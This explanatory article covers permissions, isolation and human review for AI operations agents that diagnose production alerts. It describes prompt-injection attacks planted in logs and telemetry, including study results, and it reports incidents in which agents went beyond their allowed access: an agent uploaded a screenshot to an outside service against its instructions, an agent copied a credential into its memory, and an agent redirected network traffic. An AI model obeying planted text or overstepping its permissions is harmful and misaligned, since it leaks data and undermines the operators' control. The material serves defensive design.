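# AI agents that investigate production alerts and propose code changes: permissions, handoff and review

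## What operations agents do and where their authority ends

An operations agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that engineers have connected to the tools they use to maintain running software. When a live system misbehaves, the agent reads its logs, measurements and code, works out a likely cause and proposes a remedy. Cloud providers sell such agents, and several technology companies have built their own. Many of these agents cannot apply the remedy themselves, so an engineer, or a release process that engineers control, has to apply it.

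This is because a wrong diagnosis wastes some of an engineer's time, while a wrong action on a live system can turn a small fault into an outage or destroy data. It is easier to understand where designers limit agents' authority after looking at how people ran these systems before agents.

### Running a live service

A large web application usually consists of many separate programs, called services, that send requests to one another. *Production* is the set of live systems that users depend on, as opposed to the test and staging copies where engineers try things out. Every service in production records *telemetry* about itself. Logs are line-by-line records of events, metrics are numbers measured over time, and traces follow one request through all the services it touches. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's 2016 book on running large services, recommends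 four metrics above all others: how long requests take, how many arrive, what share fail, and how close the service is to its capacity limits.

A monitoring program sends an *alert* when a metric crosses a set limit. The *on-call engineer* is the person whose turn it is to respond, day or night. An *incident* is a disruption, or the threat of one, that people decide needs a response. Google's *Introduction*, from the same book, reserves alerts for events that need immediate human action. Events that can wait a few days become tickets in a queue, and the rest go into logs that people read only when they have a reason to. The chapter allows an average of at most two events per shift of 8 to 12 hours, because an engineer who gets more cannot investigate them thoroughly. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) relays a claim by the president of NeuBird, which sells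 operations agents, that some customers were getting millions of alerts a day when they signed on. The figure comes from a vendor, and few of those messages can have been alerts in Google's strict sense, but it suggests that the buyers are companies with more alerts than their engineers can investigate.

Changes reach production by a separate route. An engineer edits a copy of the code and opens a *pull request*, a proposed change that must pass checks and be approved before anyone merges it into the shared code. Automated tests run the changed code on cases with known right answers, and a colleague reads the change. After the merge, a deployment pipeline (a series of scripts) builds the new version and installs it in production. Careful teams begin with a *canary release*, which applies the change to only a small share of traffic, and prepare a *rollback*, which restores the earlier version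 or setting.

Google's *Introduction* attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, and Hilton (2017), an engineer at Google, wrote that its reliability teams assume every new release may contain bugs. An investigator therefore checks recent changes early. Remedies also call for caution, because each one is itself a change to a live system.

### Stopping the harm and removing the cause

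In an invented example, an online shop's checkout service normally fails on 0.2% of requests. The team releases a new version, and within minutes the failure rate rises to 4%. At 500 requests a minute, that means 20 failures a minute instead of one. This triggers the alert the team has set at 1%.

The release had switched on a setting that makes the service reuse its database connections instead of opening a new one for each request. The service connects to its database through a client library, a package of ready-made code, and the shop's version is years out of date. This version does not check whether the database has closed an idle connection, so some requests go out over dead connections and fail. Forty of the shop's services use the same library.

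Finding this out is *diagnosis*, which does not by itself help customers. Switching the setting off again is *mitigation*, an action that stops the harm quickly, whether or not it removes the cause. The failure rate falls back to 0.2%, but all 40 services still use the defective library. The lasting fix is to move them to a current library, which could take weeks. Google's monitoring chapter defines a root cause as a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way, and it allows for several in one incident. Here the defective library is one root cause, and the tests are arguably another because they never leave a connection idle.

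The order of these steps matters. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells engineers to resist looking for the root cause during a major outage. They should first get the system working as well as it can, by diverting traffic or disabling parts of it if necessary, and save the logs for later. The chapter compares them to novice pilots, who learn that their first job in an emergency is to fly the airplane. A partial diagnosis can therefore be enough to act on. The timing of the checkout release is reason enough to revert the setting well before anyone has found the dead connections, but not to rewrite 40 services.

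That larger job is a *code migration*, a coordinated change that moves code from one library, language version, interface or data layout to another. Engineers also use "migration" for a database schema migration, which alters the structure of the stored data, for instance by splitting one column of customer names into two. A schema migration can be harder to undo. If the new client library causes problems, the team can usually reinstall the previous version of the service, and its tables will be unchanged. After a schema migration, the old code may no longer fit the tables, and if the migration deleted a column, reinstalling the old code will not restore its data. The checkout fix changes no tables, so it avoids these risks.

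### From alert to release

Suppose the shop has an operations agent and keeps its settings in the same repository as its code, so that changes to settings are also made through pull requests.

1. **Alert.** The monitoring program reports that more than 1% of checkout requests are failing.
2. **Investigation.** The agent reads metrics, logs, release history and code, and finds that the failures began with the release and occur on reused connections.
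3. **Proposal.** The agent recommends reverting the setting and drafts a pull request to do it, with the evidence attached.
4. **Review.** Automated tests run, and the on-call engineer accepts or rejects the change.
5. **Release.** The pipeline puts the old setting back into production.
6. **Verification.** The failure rate returns to 0.2%, or it does not, and the investigation resumes.

A read-only agent stops after the proposal. Meesala (2026), in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents*, puts the stopping point in just this place: the agent may draft a pull request but not merge it, and may recommend a deployment but not trigger it. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, Google's name for running services with software engineers, and it turns up in many product names.)

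An agent that opens pull requests needs a *write right* (permission to change a system's state) in the code repository, though it holds only a *read right* (permission to inspect) in production. It is "read-only" towards production only as long as nothing in the repository is released automatically. If a company's pipeline automatically deploys every merged change, an agent with the right to merge can also release changes to production.

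Verifying a fix requires only read access, so the agent can return for this last step. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a case in which the company's on-call agent used the error rate to confirm that an engineer's revert had worked.

Read-only access limits how an agent can test its explanation of an alert. Kiro's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, which draws on the experience of a team that runs a coding assistant, notes that one dip in availability might come from a capacity problem, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm. *Effective Troubleshooting* gives two ways to decide between such hypotheses. An engineer can compare each one with the observed state of the system, or can "treat" the system by changing it in a controlled way and watching the result. A read-only agent can only make the comparison. It can show that the checkout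 failures began with the release, but it cannot switch the setting off to see whether they stop. When an engineer approves that change as a mitigation, the result also tests the agent's hypothesis.

### Least privilege and separation of duties

This arrangement follows two rules. *Least privilege* means giving an account, whether a person's or a program's, only the rights its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. *Separation of duties* means that whoever prepares a change cannot also approve and release it.

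Least privilege and separation of duties are both decades older than AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed least privilege among their design principles for secure computer systems in 1975, and accountants had long kept the person who authorises a payment separate from the person who records it. Both principles were meant to guard against honest mistakes, stolen credentials and dishonest insiders. Narrow rights limit the damage any of these can do, and involving a second person means that two people have to fail before the harm gets through. The same reasoning applies when an AI agent takes the place of the first person.

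An agent can be wrong in fluent, confident prose, works faster than anyone can watch, and reads logs in which an attacker may have planted instructions. In *AI in SRE*, a paper on Google's own practice, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues rule out letting agents work under their developers' standing credentials, because a single errant prompt could then bring down serving infrastructure worldwide. Instead, each agent gets its own identity and receives access on demand. For the checkout agent, least privilege would mean read access to the service's telemetry, release history and code, plus the right to open a pull request, but no access to customers' payment details, which the diagnosis didn't need.

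### Google's autonomy levels

Some operations agents do more than propose changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade agents by how many of the steps have moved from people to automation.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves | Who executes | Who handles new, multi-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Human | Human | Human |
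| L2, partial | Automation | Human | Automation | Human |
| L3, high | Automation | Automation, in defined cases | Automation, in defined cases | Human |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

Google's original table heads the approval column "Mitigate", but the definitions that accompany it call the same step "Approve".

The read-only checkout agent sits at L1, where it still has some value. Google compared incidents with and without an AI-written hypothesis about the cause, and found that the hypothesis alone cut the average time to mitigation by 10%. At L2, the agent could restore the old setting itself once the engineer agreed. At L3, it would do so without asking, provided that someone had already defined this kind of revert as safe, and the engineer would often just get a notice. At L4, the agent would try something else if the revert failed, and would keep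 working on the incident until the service was stable.

L3 is in tension with separation of duties because automation both approves and executes actions. Google addresses this by requiring the agent that reasons about the incident to submit its plan to a separate control program, which runs fixed safety checks and can pass the decision back to a person.

Several systems were in use by the end of 2026, with different degrees of authority. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, put DevOps Agent on general release in March and has since renamed it Ops Agent; it investigates incidents but carries out an operation only after someone approves it (AWS, 2026). Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent starts with read-only access, and customers can then let it act with or without approval. Google runs AI Alert, a read-only agent with about two minutes to gather evidence before a person sees the alert, and AI Operator,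 which works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. Anthropic's agent handles failures in the company's build-and-test systems, and its work most often ends with a pull request for the on-call engineer. GitHub's CI Doctor does similar work on failed automated checks. *Meet the Workflows* (GitHub, 2026) reports that people merged 9 of the 13 pull requests it proposed. The sample is too small to say much about quality, but it shows that a proposed change still depends on a person merging it. NeuBird's Incident Command, new in December 2026, makes an agent the incident commander, the role that directs the response, and brings people in when it needs their judgement.

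Builders disagree about whether human approval should be permanent. Meesala treats it as a permanent part of the design. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google treat L2 as a short stage for building trust, or as the fallback when a safety check fails. Microsoft similarly advises starting with approval for each action and dropping it once confident in the pattern. Neither side has published evidence that settles the question. Meesala tested a self-built agent on a simulated system with injected failures. Google's AI Operator has run on thousands of real incidents, but the paper gives no figure for how often its unapproved mitigations were wrong.

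## Giving the agent read access without hidden ways to cause harm

An operations agent has to read a lot before it can propose anything. Because reading seems harmless, a team can easily grant too much access. An agent that can't change production might still close an alert before anyone has looked at it, or send customer data to a company the organization has never dealt with.

To set up the access, the team creates an identity for the agent, lists the sources it needs, and writes read-only roles limited to those sources. The team then issues short-lived credentials and logs every call.

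### A separate identity

Azure SRE Agent automatically gets a "managed identity", an account it uses to log in to other systems. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, this account has no permissions until the customer assigns it a group of resources.

Letting the agent use the login of the engineer who installs it defeats the design, though it works at once because the engineer already has access to everything an investigation might touch. If the shop's engineer can restart services, change settings and approve pull requests, the agent can too, and only its instructions stop it. It could open a pull request under another account and approve it under the engineer's, and the repository would count that as a second person's review. The logs would show the engineer's name beside every call, so nobody could tell afterwards which calls the agent had made. If the agent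 misbehaved during an incident, the team couldn't revoke its access without also revoking the engineer's.

A separate identity with narrow rights of its own, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues require at Google, avoids these problems.

An agent can also pass its authority to the people who use it. Some employees who share an agent have fewer rights than it does, so someone who isn't allowed to read the payment service's logs could ask the agent to read them. Security engineers call a program misused this way a *confused deputy*. In an August 2026 account of what it learned from running Azure SRE Agent in production for a year, Microsoft says that the caller's role may limit what the agent can do, but the agent must never expand the caller's permissions. The role therefore determines, before the model starts reasoning, which tools, memory and credentials are available.

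### Sources and read-only roles

The list of sources has to include more than the failing service. In the checkout example, the service's logs show that requests fail on reused connections, but the cause is visible only in the database's settings and connection metrics, which show that the database closes idle connections. An agent that can read only the checkout service's data could identify the right release and still not explain the fault. AWS warns customers about this problem and tells them to include the networks, data stores and other infrastructure that an application depends on.

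Only the policy attached to the agent's role limits what AWS's agent can read. A role is a named set of permissions, and the policy is the text that spells them out. The agent also draws a map of the application, which a customer could easily mistake for a list of what the agent can read. The map may show resources that the agent cannot open and omit others that it can. A policy can name individual actions, such as fetching a metric, and restrict them to resources with certain names or labels, or to certain regions. AWS recommends naming actions one by one instead of using a wildcard, which permits every action whose name fits a pattern. The shop could allow its agent to read functions whose names begin with "checkout", plus the one database they use.

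Many customers will prefer the ready-made policy that AWS supplies, but AWS can change it for everyone who uses it. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, counted nine versions between 26 March and 2 July. Several replaced single actions with wildcards, and the last two only added permissions. A team that reviewed the policy in March was therefore using a broader one by July. Version 7 also set up a separate block for write actions, although the policy is mainly for reading.

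Customers can give the agent more read rights. Takayama's list includes reading items in database tables, reading stored application parameters and decrypting files. None of these rights lets the agent change anything, but applications often keep passwords among their parameters, so an agent with these rights could read secrets it doesn't need to diagnose the checkout fault.

Some read operations also need write permission. Takayama gave the agent full administrator rights and asked it to count events in an audit table using Athena, an AWS service that runs queries over stored files. Athena scanned about 6.25 gigabytes, then failed because it had no permission to save the result to a storage folder. This fits AWS's statement that the agent applies its own internal limits even when a customer grants it more access. It is only one operation in one test, but it is a useful outside check on AWS's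 claim. A team that builds its own agent has no such extra limits unless it adds them. To allow such queries, it can permit writes to a single folder that no other system reads.

### Short-lived credentials and a log the agent cannot edit

A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity. If it expires after a few minutes, someone who finds it in an old log file the next day can't use it. Expiry does little to prevent misuse during the investigation, since an agent can make a harmful call seconds after receiving a valid token. The credential therefore also has to be limited to the access the investigation needs.

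The log should show what the agent read as well as what it did. AWS's agent keeps a journal of each reasoning step and action, and cannot alter its entries. CloudTrail, AWS's general audit service, separately records who called the agent, when, and from which IP address.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes in more detail what such a record must hold. It recommends that the *harness*, the program that runs the model's tool calls and assembles the text it reads, keep the record, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The harness records the source of each piece of text, how far to trust it, and where it went next, along with the permission in force for each action. Every entry contains a short fingerprint of the one before, so editing or deleting an entry leaves a mismatch. Existing logs often lack basic fields. The paper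 cites a study that replayed stored agent runs and found that they rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times.

A chain of fingerprints cannot record calls that bypass the harness, and it offers no protection if an attacker controls the harness. The log also becomes sensitive because it collects whatever the agent has read. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping keyed fingerprints in the chain and the full text in a separate store with restricted access.

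### What counts as a write

Azure SRE Agent offers two permission levels, Reader and Privileged, and Microsoft recommends Reader for read-only diagnostics. Both levels come with four preassigned roles. Three grant only read access, but the fourth, Monitoring Contributor, lets the agent acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings. Microsoft includes it so that the agent can manage alerts without further setup.

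The agent can do damage with this role. If the checkout agent closes the alert by mistake, the failures continue at 20 a minute and the on-call engineer may think someone has dealt with them. If it raises the alert's limit from 1% to 5%, the same fault won't trigger an alert next time, because it affects only 4% of requests. The role also applies to the whole Azure subscription, which can hold many applications, while the other three roles apply only to the resource groups the customer selects. The agent could therefore silence alerts for services whose logs it cannot open.

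A customer who keeps this role can protect against it by also checking the failure rate from a system the agent cannot reach. Another exception to the Reader level lets an administrator lend the agent their own rights for one operation.

Permission names are a poor guide to the harm an agent can cause, so a team has to ask who or what will act on anything the agent creates. AWS says its agent's tools cannot change resources, except by opening tickets and support cases. A support case sends text outside the company to AWS. A ticket may trigger an automated job or another agent, and that agent may have more permissions than the one that wrote the ticket.

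Chat messages raise the same concern. Colleagues act on them, and some companies let programs start jobs from them. Many chat services also fetch a preview of any link in a message, which sends any data in the link's address to the linked site.

An agent's memory consists of notes it saves in one investigation and reads in another. A false note can therefore cause harm weeks later, when the agent is working with an engineer who never saw the note's source. Shah and Kathrotia describe a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the planted instructions, and recalled them later on other sites. Accurate notes can also become misleading when a memory system merges them, because it may keep a claim but drop the warning attached to it. For example, "according to an unknown user's error message, the database version causes checkout errors" may become "the database version causes checkout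 errors". In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this kind of loss occurred in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label with each note to show its source's level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

Creating a branch, a separate copy of the code for drafting a change, also leaves production unchanged. But many repositories run automated tests on every branch, and those tests execute the agent's code on a machine that may hold passwords for the deployment pipeline. The team should run tests on the agent's branches without those passwords and prevent the agent from editing the files that define the pipeline.

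Applied to the checkout example, these considerations give the following permissions.

| Resource | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout logs, metrics and traces | Read, with customers' text masked | They show when the failures began and that they occur on reused connections |
| Database settings and connection metrics | Read | They show that the database closes idle connections |
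| Database tables | Nothing | The diagnosis needs no customer records, and a heavy query could slow the shop |
| Release history | Read | It ties the failures to the new setting |
| Code and settings repository | Read, push branches under its own prefix, open pull requests | The agent has to draft the revert, and an engineer merges it |
| Main branch and pipeline files | Read | A change here could reach production or expose the pipeline's passwords |
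| Alerts and monitoring settings | Read | Closing the alert or raising its limit would hide the failures |
| Incident chat channel | Post plain text to this channel only | The engineer needs the findings, but a link could carry data out |
| Tickets | Read those about checkout | A new ticket could start other automation |
| Agent memory | Read, and suggest notes for an engineer to accept | A false note would mislead later investigations |
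| Password store | Nothing | Tools can log in without showing the agent a password |
| Internet | Reach only addresses on a short list | The agent needs the repository and the telemetry, and little else |
| Audit log | Nothing | The harness writes it, so the agent cannot hide its own actions |

### Three ingredients of a data leak

An agent that cannot write to production can still leak sensitive data to an attacker if it has access to that data, reads untrusted input and has an outbound channel. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. At the shop, an attacker might place an order with instructions in the delivery note to look up a password in a settings file and send it to the attacker's website. The order fails, and the application copies the note into its error log. The agent reads the log while investigating and follows the instructions. Planting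 instructions in material that an agent reads is called *prompt injection*.

The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Sensitive data is the hardest to rule out, because it turns up where it shouldn't. AWS, for example, does not filter personal information out of its agent's summaries, and advises customers to remove it from their logs before storing them. Outbound traffic is easier to block, since an investigation needs to reach few destinations.

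An agent that investigates alerts will read untrusted input, because applications log errors together with the requests that caused them, and outsiders write those requests. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives file names, request parameters and browser identification strings as examples. The sender chooses all of these, and an accurate log copies them word for word. Security tools also log text that attackers write. Churchill (2026), in *The firewall blocked the attack*, recounts a demonstration by the security firm Tenet in which a firewall correctly blocked a hostile request and then logged it. An operations agent later read the log entry and followed the instructions in it, redirecting the company's web and email traffic. By Churchill's account, this worked in nine of ten attempts against one frontier coding agent. A read-only agent could not have changed the company's network settings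 as this agent did, but it would still have read the attacker's instructions in the log.

### Manipulated telemetry in experiments

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies how far outsiders can steer an operations agent through its telemetry. ("AIOps" is short for AI in IT operations.) An attacker with no login or inside knowledge sends faulty requests to a public website, which records them as errors along with some of the attacker's text. The burst of errors can also trigger the alert that starts the agent. The text gives a believable but false cause for the errors and suggests a fix that would weaken the system, such as going back to a software version with a known security hole. It contains no orders to the agent.

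Pasquini and colleagues tested this on three simulated applications, with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. Even against the most resistant pairing of agent and model, it succeeded 82% of the time. Another model judged whether the agent's fix matched the attacker's. The researchers checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no errors.

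An attack counted as successful once the agent proposed the harmful fix, whether or not anyone carried it out, so read-only access would not have lowered the success rate. An engineer would have had to decide whether to act on the bad recommendation, and the agents made that harder by adding true details of their own. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and included it in the false explanation, which made the diagnosis look better researched than it was.

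The same agents resisted cruder attacks much better. On the set-up that had been easiest to attack, Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions and requests to play a character without ethical limits. None worked, and in about half the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. Two later studies found a similar pattern. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026), GPT-4o mini sorted security log entries into harmless and malicious. Explicit commands to ignore instructions never changed its verdict, but false claims of authority led it to pass 68% of malicious entries as harmless. In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), GPT-4o resisted an obvious injection in all five trials but obeyed one disguised as a routine repair procedure in all five. Text that resembles ordinary operational advice is therefore more dangerous than an obvious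 injection, and operations agents read a lot of such text.

Pandey and Bhujang's model had no tools at all, so their results bear directly on agents that only report. Summaries were the most vulnerable task. When the model had no defences, text that imitated the end of the log and added a reassuring verdict spoiled 96% of summaries, usually by making the model leave out the attack or play it down. The label "benign" never appeared in that condition, so a program that searched for it would have caught nothing. Averaged over all tasks and types of attack, 26.6% of attempts succeeded without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence. Pandey and Bhujang used one small, older model and artificial logs, so the percentages may not carry over to a current product.

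Shah gave eight models tools for running commands and intercepted every command before it took effect. When told to investigate and fix problems, the models issued the planted command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). Sonnet still issued risky commands of its own in 19% of trials. Llama issued risky commands of its own on 44% of the test's harmless logs, some of which described incidents that people had already resolved. Even without an attacker, an agent is dangerous if it repeats repairs it finds in old reports.

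These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since, but the problem remains. In November, Mikhalev put a customer's note into the failure message of an automated web test (*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, 2026). One of the three open models he tried acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs, though the limits he had set outside the model held.

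### Defences against injected text

Telling the model to stay passive reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. When Shah instructed the models to report their findings without executing fixes, four of the eight never issued the planted command and three issued it in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still issued it in 30%. Removing the command tools is more reliable with any model, because the agent then has nothing to execute the command with.

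Programs that scan text for injections caught few attacks in both studies that tested them. Pasquini and colleagues tried three detectors, of which two missed every attack and the third caught 15%. In Shah's tests, Microsoft's scanner caught one of 32 attacks and Google's caught none. The scanners recognised the same text when it stood alone, so the surrounding log format evidently kept them from detecting it.

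The most effective defence in these experiments removes outsiders' text before it reaches the model. Pasquini and colleagues first send a harmless marker word through every public input of an application, then search the telemetry for it. The fields where it appears are the ones an attacker could fill. A program between the telemetry and the agent then replaces the contents of each of these fields with a neutral label, like "User 12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still link fifty errors to one user. Engineers can still read the original logs.

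With this filter in place, none of the attacks succeeded. The filter also made little difference to the agent's success rate when there was no attack. On 12 benchmark tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 with it. But the tasks covered faults such as a wrong network port, where the users' text hardly matters. If a particular character in a customer's name crashes the checkout, the filter will hide the best clue, and an engineer will have to look at the raw log.

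The filter also misses any field that the marker never reached, and it covers only telemetry. Hostile text can also reach the agent through runbooks, the written procedures that engineers follow in an incident. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) considers a poisoned runbook that recommends a destructive action to an agent looking for a root cause. AWS makes its customers responsible for connecting only trustworthy data sources. Customers can keep runbooks trustworthy by controlling who may edit them, but no operator of a public website can guarantee that its error logs are trustworthy. The agent's other limits therefore have to be designed on the assumption that some hostile text will get through.

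### Two leaks that needed no attacker

Microsoft's August 2026 account describes four failures of Azure SRE Agent, none of which involved an attack. Two of them, an unauthorised login and the shutdown of a virtual machine, were uncontrolled actions. The other two show that an agent can spread data just by trying to do its job.

In one case, a customer had left a credential in a code repository. The agent found it while investigating a problem, copied it into its report, and stored it in memory with a reminder to leave it alone. The reminder did not help, because the credential was now in two more places. A company that regularly replaces its credentials has a list of where they are kept, but that list does not include an agent's memory.

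In the other case, Microsoft's engineers asked the agent to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert. The agent had no tool for viewing images, so it found a free text-recognition service on the internet, uploaded the screenshot, and read the text that came back. Its instructions prohibited the upload, but the network did not block it. The screenshot was a test image, so no customer was harmed, but a real one could have contained names or account numbers.

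Neither leak required all three ingredients. The screenshot left the company because the agent had sensitive data and a way to send it out, while the credential spread only within the system. Labeling the agent read-only would not have prevented either leak, because its job is to read repositories and screenshots.

### Isolation and credentials the agent cannot hold

Microsoft concluded that neither a rule in the agent's instructions nor a check that runs where the agent can tamper with it can guarantee anything. In the original design, the harness ran on the same machine as the code the model wrote, so that code could read the harness's files and use the machine's network connection.

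Microsoft has since separated the model's reasoning and the harness, which stay in a trusted environment, from the commands and scripts that the model writes. Those run in a *microVM*, a small virtual computer with its own kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls memory and hardware. Microsoft chose this over containers, a lighter form of isolation, because containers share their host's kernel. The agent can install packages and run any code inside its microVM, but it cannot reach the programs that set its policy or fetch its credentials.

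The microVM's boundary also blocks all outbound traffic except to permitted destinations. If the agent tries to upload another screenshot to an unknown service, the connection fails. But this cannot stop every leak. The checkout agent needs access to GitHub to propose its revert, and an attacker could have the agent copy a stolen password into a public repository there.

Microsoft therefore lets the agent use credentials without ever holding them. When the checkout agent pushes its branch, the steps are as follows.

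1. The ordinary `git` program asks for a credential, just as it would on an engineer's laptop.
2. It receives a *handle*, a string that has no value anywhere else.
3. `git` sends its request, with the handle, to a proxy outside the microVM. All outbound traffic has to pass through this proxy.
4. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, this repository and this operation, and that nobody has used it before.
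5. The proxy swaps the handle for a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request to GitHub.

The real credential never enters the microVM, so the agent cannot print it, save it to memory or send it anywhere. A handle for the shop's repository does not work on a public repository, even though both are on GitHub.

This would not have prevented the first leak. That credential was ordinary text in a file the agent had permission to read, and no proxy had issued it. For such cases, Microsoft was internally piloting a filter in August that removes secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it. The filter can only remove secrets it recognises. Until such filters are reliable, a team can search its repositories and logs for passwords before connecting an agent to them, and replace any it finds.

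Microsoft also found gaps in the boundary itself. In one case, the agent could still perform a blocked action through a different tool. In another, an outside tool server could expand what it offered after Microsoft had approved it, and the connection protocol would not have revealed the change. A team therefore has to test each restriction through every tool the agent has, and repeat the test when a supplier changes a tool.

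Azure SRE Agent has unrestricted internet access by default. Microsoft's guide to the product's settings, *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)*, lists two other modes. One limits the agent to a list of addresses. The other, which Microsoft recommends for production, sends most traffic through the customer's own network and firewall. Administrators can still switch on exceptions for code repositories, package downloads and outside tool servers. Connectors, the links to other services, use the public internet even in this mode while the feature is in preview.

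Blocking traffic can also keep the agent from seeing evidence. If the firewall cuts off a log store, the agent reports the failed connection and continues with the sources it can still reach, so the engineer gets an incomplete investigation. Microsoft advises customers to run the agent on a representative incident after they change the network settings. The shop could replay the checkout failure to confirm that the agent can still see the database's connection metrics.

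## Allowing the agent to carry out one approved action

A read-only agent may find the cause of the checkout failures within minutes, but the failures continue until someone applies the fix. At a failure rate of 4%, 19 more requests fail every minute than usual. If the on-call engineer takes 15 minutes to wake up, open a laptop, read the pull request and merge it, another 285 requests fail. Most of them would succeed if the agent could switch the setting off as soon as the engineer agreed by phone.

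To carry out an approved action, the agent needs write access to production, and the team has to make sure that this access covers only that action and ends when the action is finished. AWS issues credentials that work only for the approved operation. Microsoft combines the agent's permissions with a setting that makes it ask before acting, and Google routes every change through a separate program that checks it.

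After a direct change to production, the pull request is still needed because the code repository holds the faulty value, and the next release would copy it back. An engineer has to merge the revert, but can do it in the morning.

### AWS: credentials for one operation

By default, AWS's agent still cannot change a customer's resources. According to AWS's *What's new* (2026), customers have been able to switch on "directed actions" since 25 August. These are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the feature in its first week. It works like this:

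1. An administrator registers a role for write actions and switches the feature on.
2. The agent proposes an operation on a particular resource and pauses.
3. An operator approves or rejects the proposal.
4. After an approval, AWS issues temporary credentials for the role, together with a *session policy*, an extra set of permissions that covers only the approved operation and resource.
5. The agent makes the change with these credentials.

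The credentials permit only what the role and the session policy both allow. If the role allows a thousand operations and the session policy allows one of them, the agent can perform only that one. If the operator approves an operation that the role doesn't allow, the attempt fails. A session policy can include only operations on a list that AWS maintains.

The agent does not perform some operations even if its role and the operator allow them. It does not delete resources, because AWS wants operators to do that with their own credentials. It does not modify *permission boundaries*, which AWS describes as a limit on the agent's permissions that holds even if someone changes its policies. It also does not pass roles to other services. If it could, it would be able to start a server with an administrator's role and use programs on that server to act with an administrator's rights. When an operator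 asks for one of these operations, the agent declines, explains why and, where possible, describes how to do it by hand.

These limits matter because the ready-made policy for the role has become very broad. In June, the first version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) allowed ten operations, such as changing a function's settings, modifying a database server or editing an alarm. On 19 August, six days before the feature came out, AWS replaced the list with a rule that allows every operation except those of nine identity and account services. Eight exceptions allow harmless requests to those services, such as listing roles. The new version applies to every resource in the account and will cover any service AWS launches later, unless AWS edits the policy again.

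The new policy already excludes changing permission boundaries and passing roles, so those two refusals mainly protect customers who write a broader policy. It does allow deletion in most services, so preventing it depends on the agent's built-in refusal. That refusal may not cover every way of losing a resource. CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building infrastructure from a template, can delete a resource when an update leaves it out of the template, and the June policy allowed such updates. The console shows which operations a session policy can contain, so a team can check whether these updates are included.

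Takayama's test used two faults from an AWS demonstration. In the first, he deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent planned to restore the rule, but this operation was not on the supported list. The second was a network routing fault. The agent asked for permission to add a route, Takayama pressed the approval button, and the application recovered.

| Layer | Restore the firewall rule | Add the route |
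|---|---|---|
| Role with the June policy | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Role with the August policy | Allowed | Allowed |
| AWS's supported list in late August | Missing | Included |
| Result | Blocked | Ran after approval |

The test shows that the supported list can block an operation that the role allows. The drawback is that an engineer would have had to restore the firewall rule by hand. AWS decides what is on the list, and a customer with the August policy will automatically be able to approve most operations that AWS adds. The shop can prevent this by writing its own policy, which might allow only updates to the checkout service.

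On 20 November, AWS later extended directed actions to GitHub, GitLab, Azure DevOps, ServiceNow and PagerDuty (AWS, *Document history*, 2026). A session policy restricts only AWS credentials, so actions in these services are limited by the permissions the customer granted when connecting them. If the shop's GitHub connection includes permission to merge, an approved action could release code.

On 2 December, AWS added documentation for mitigation plans that an operator can run one stage at a time, stop partway and roll back. This helps with a dilemma Microsoft describes in its August account. Engineers who approve every step are still operating the system themselves through a different interface, but if they approve only the plan, everything after that runs unchecked. Running the plan in stages lets an engineer see whether the first change worked before allowing the second.

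### Azure: permissions and run modes

Azure SRE Agent's permissions determine which resources it can change, and its *run mode* determines whether it needs approval first. In Review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for someone to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports what it did. Microsoft describes the following behaviour for write operations in its June 2026 guide to run modes.

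| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the permission | Asks for consent, then acts with its own permission | Acts at once |
| Agent lacks the permission | Asks to act with a user's rights | Asks to act with a user's rights |

The bottom row shows the exception to read-only access mentioned earlier, which Microsoft calls *on-behalf-of* access. After an administrator consents, Microsoft's login service gives the agent temporary access to perform the operation as that administrator. The agent's own permissions don't change. An agent without write permission has to ask in either mode, so withholding that permission is a stronger safeguard than choosing Review, which a later settings change could undo.

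The weakness of on-behalf-of access is that the limit becomes the administrator's rights, which are usually much broader than the agent's. An Azure administrator can approve an operation far outside the resources the agent normally works with, whereas in AWS's design no approval can exceed the role. Microsoft lists the command that assigns roles among the write commands the agent can run, so an administrator who is allowed to assign roles could give the agent lasting write access with one careless approval.

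The agent has some fixed limits of its own. It refuses to run delete commands or any command for Key Vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. It also checks for management locks, which administrators can place on a resource to prevent changes. If the shop put a read-only lock on its customer database, the agent would refuse to modify the database, whichever mode it was in.

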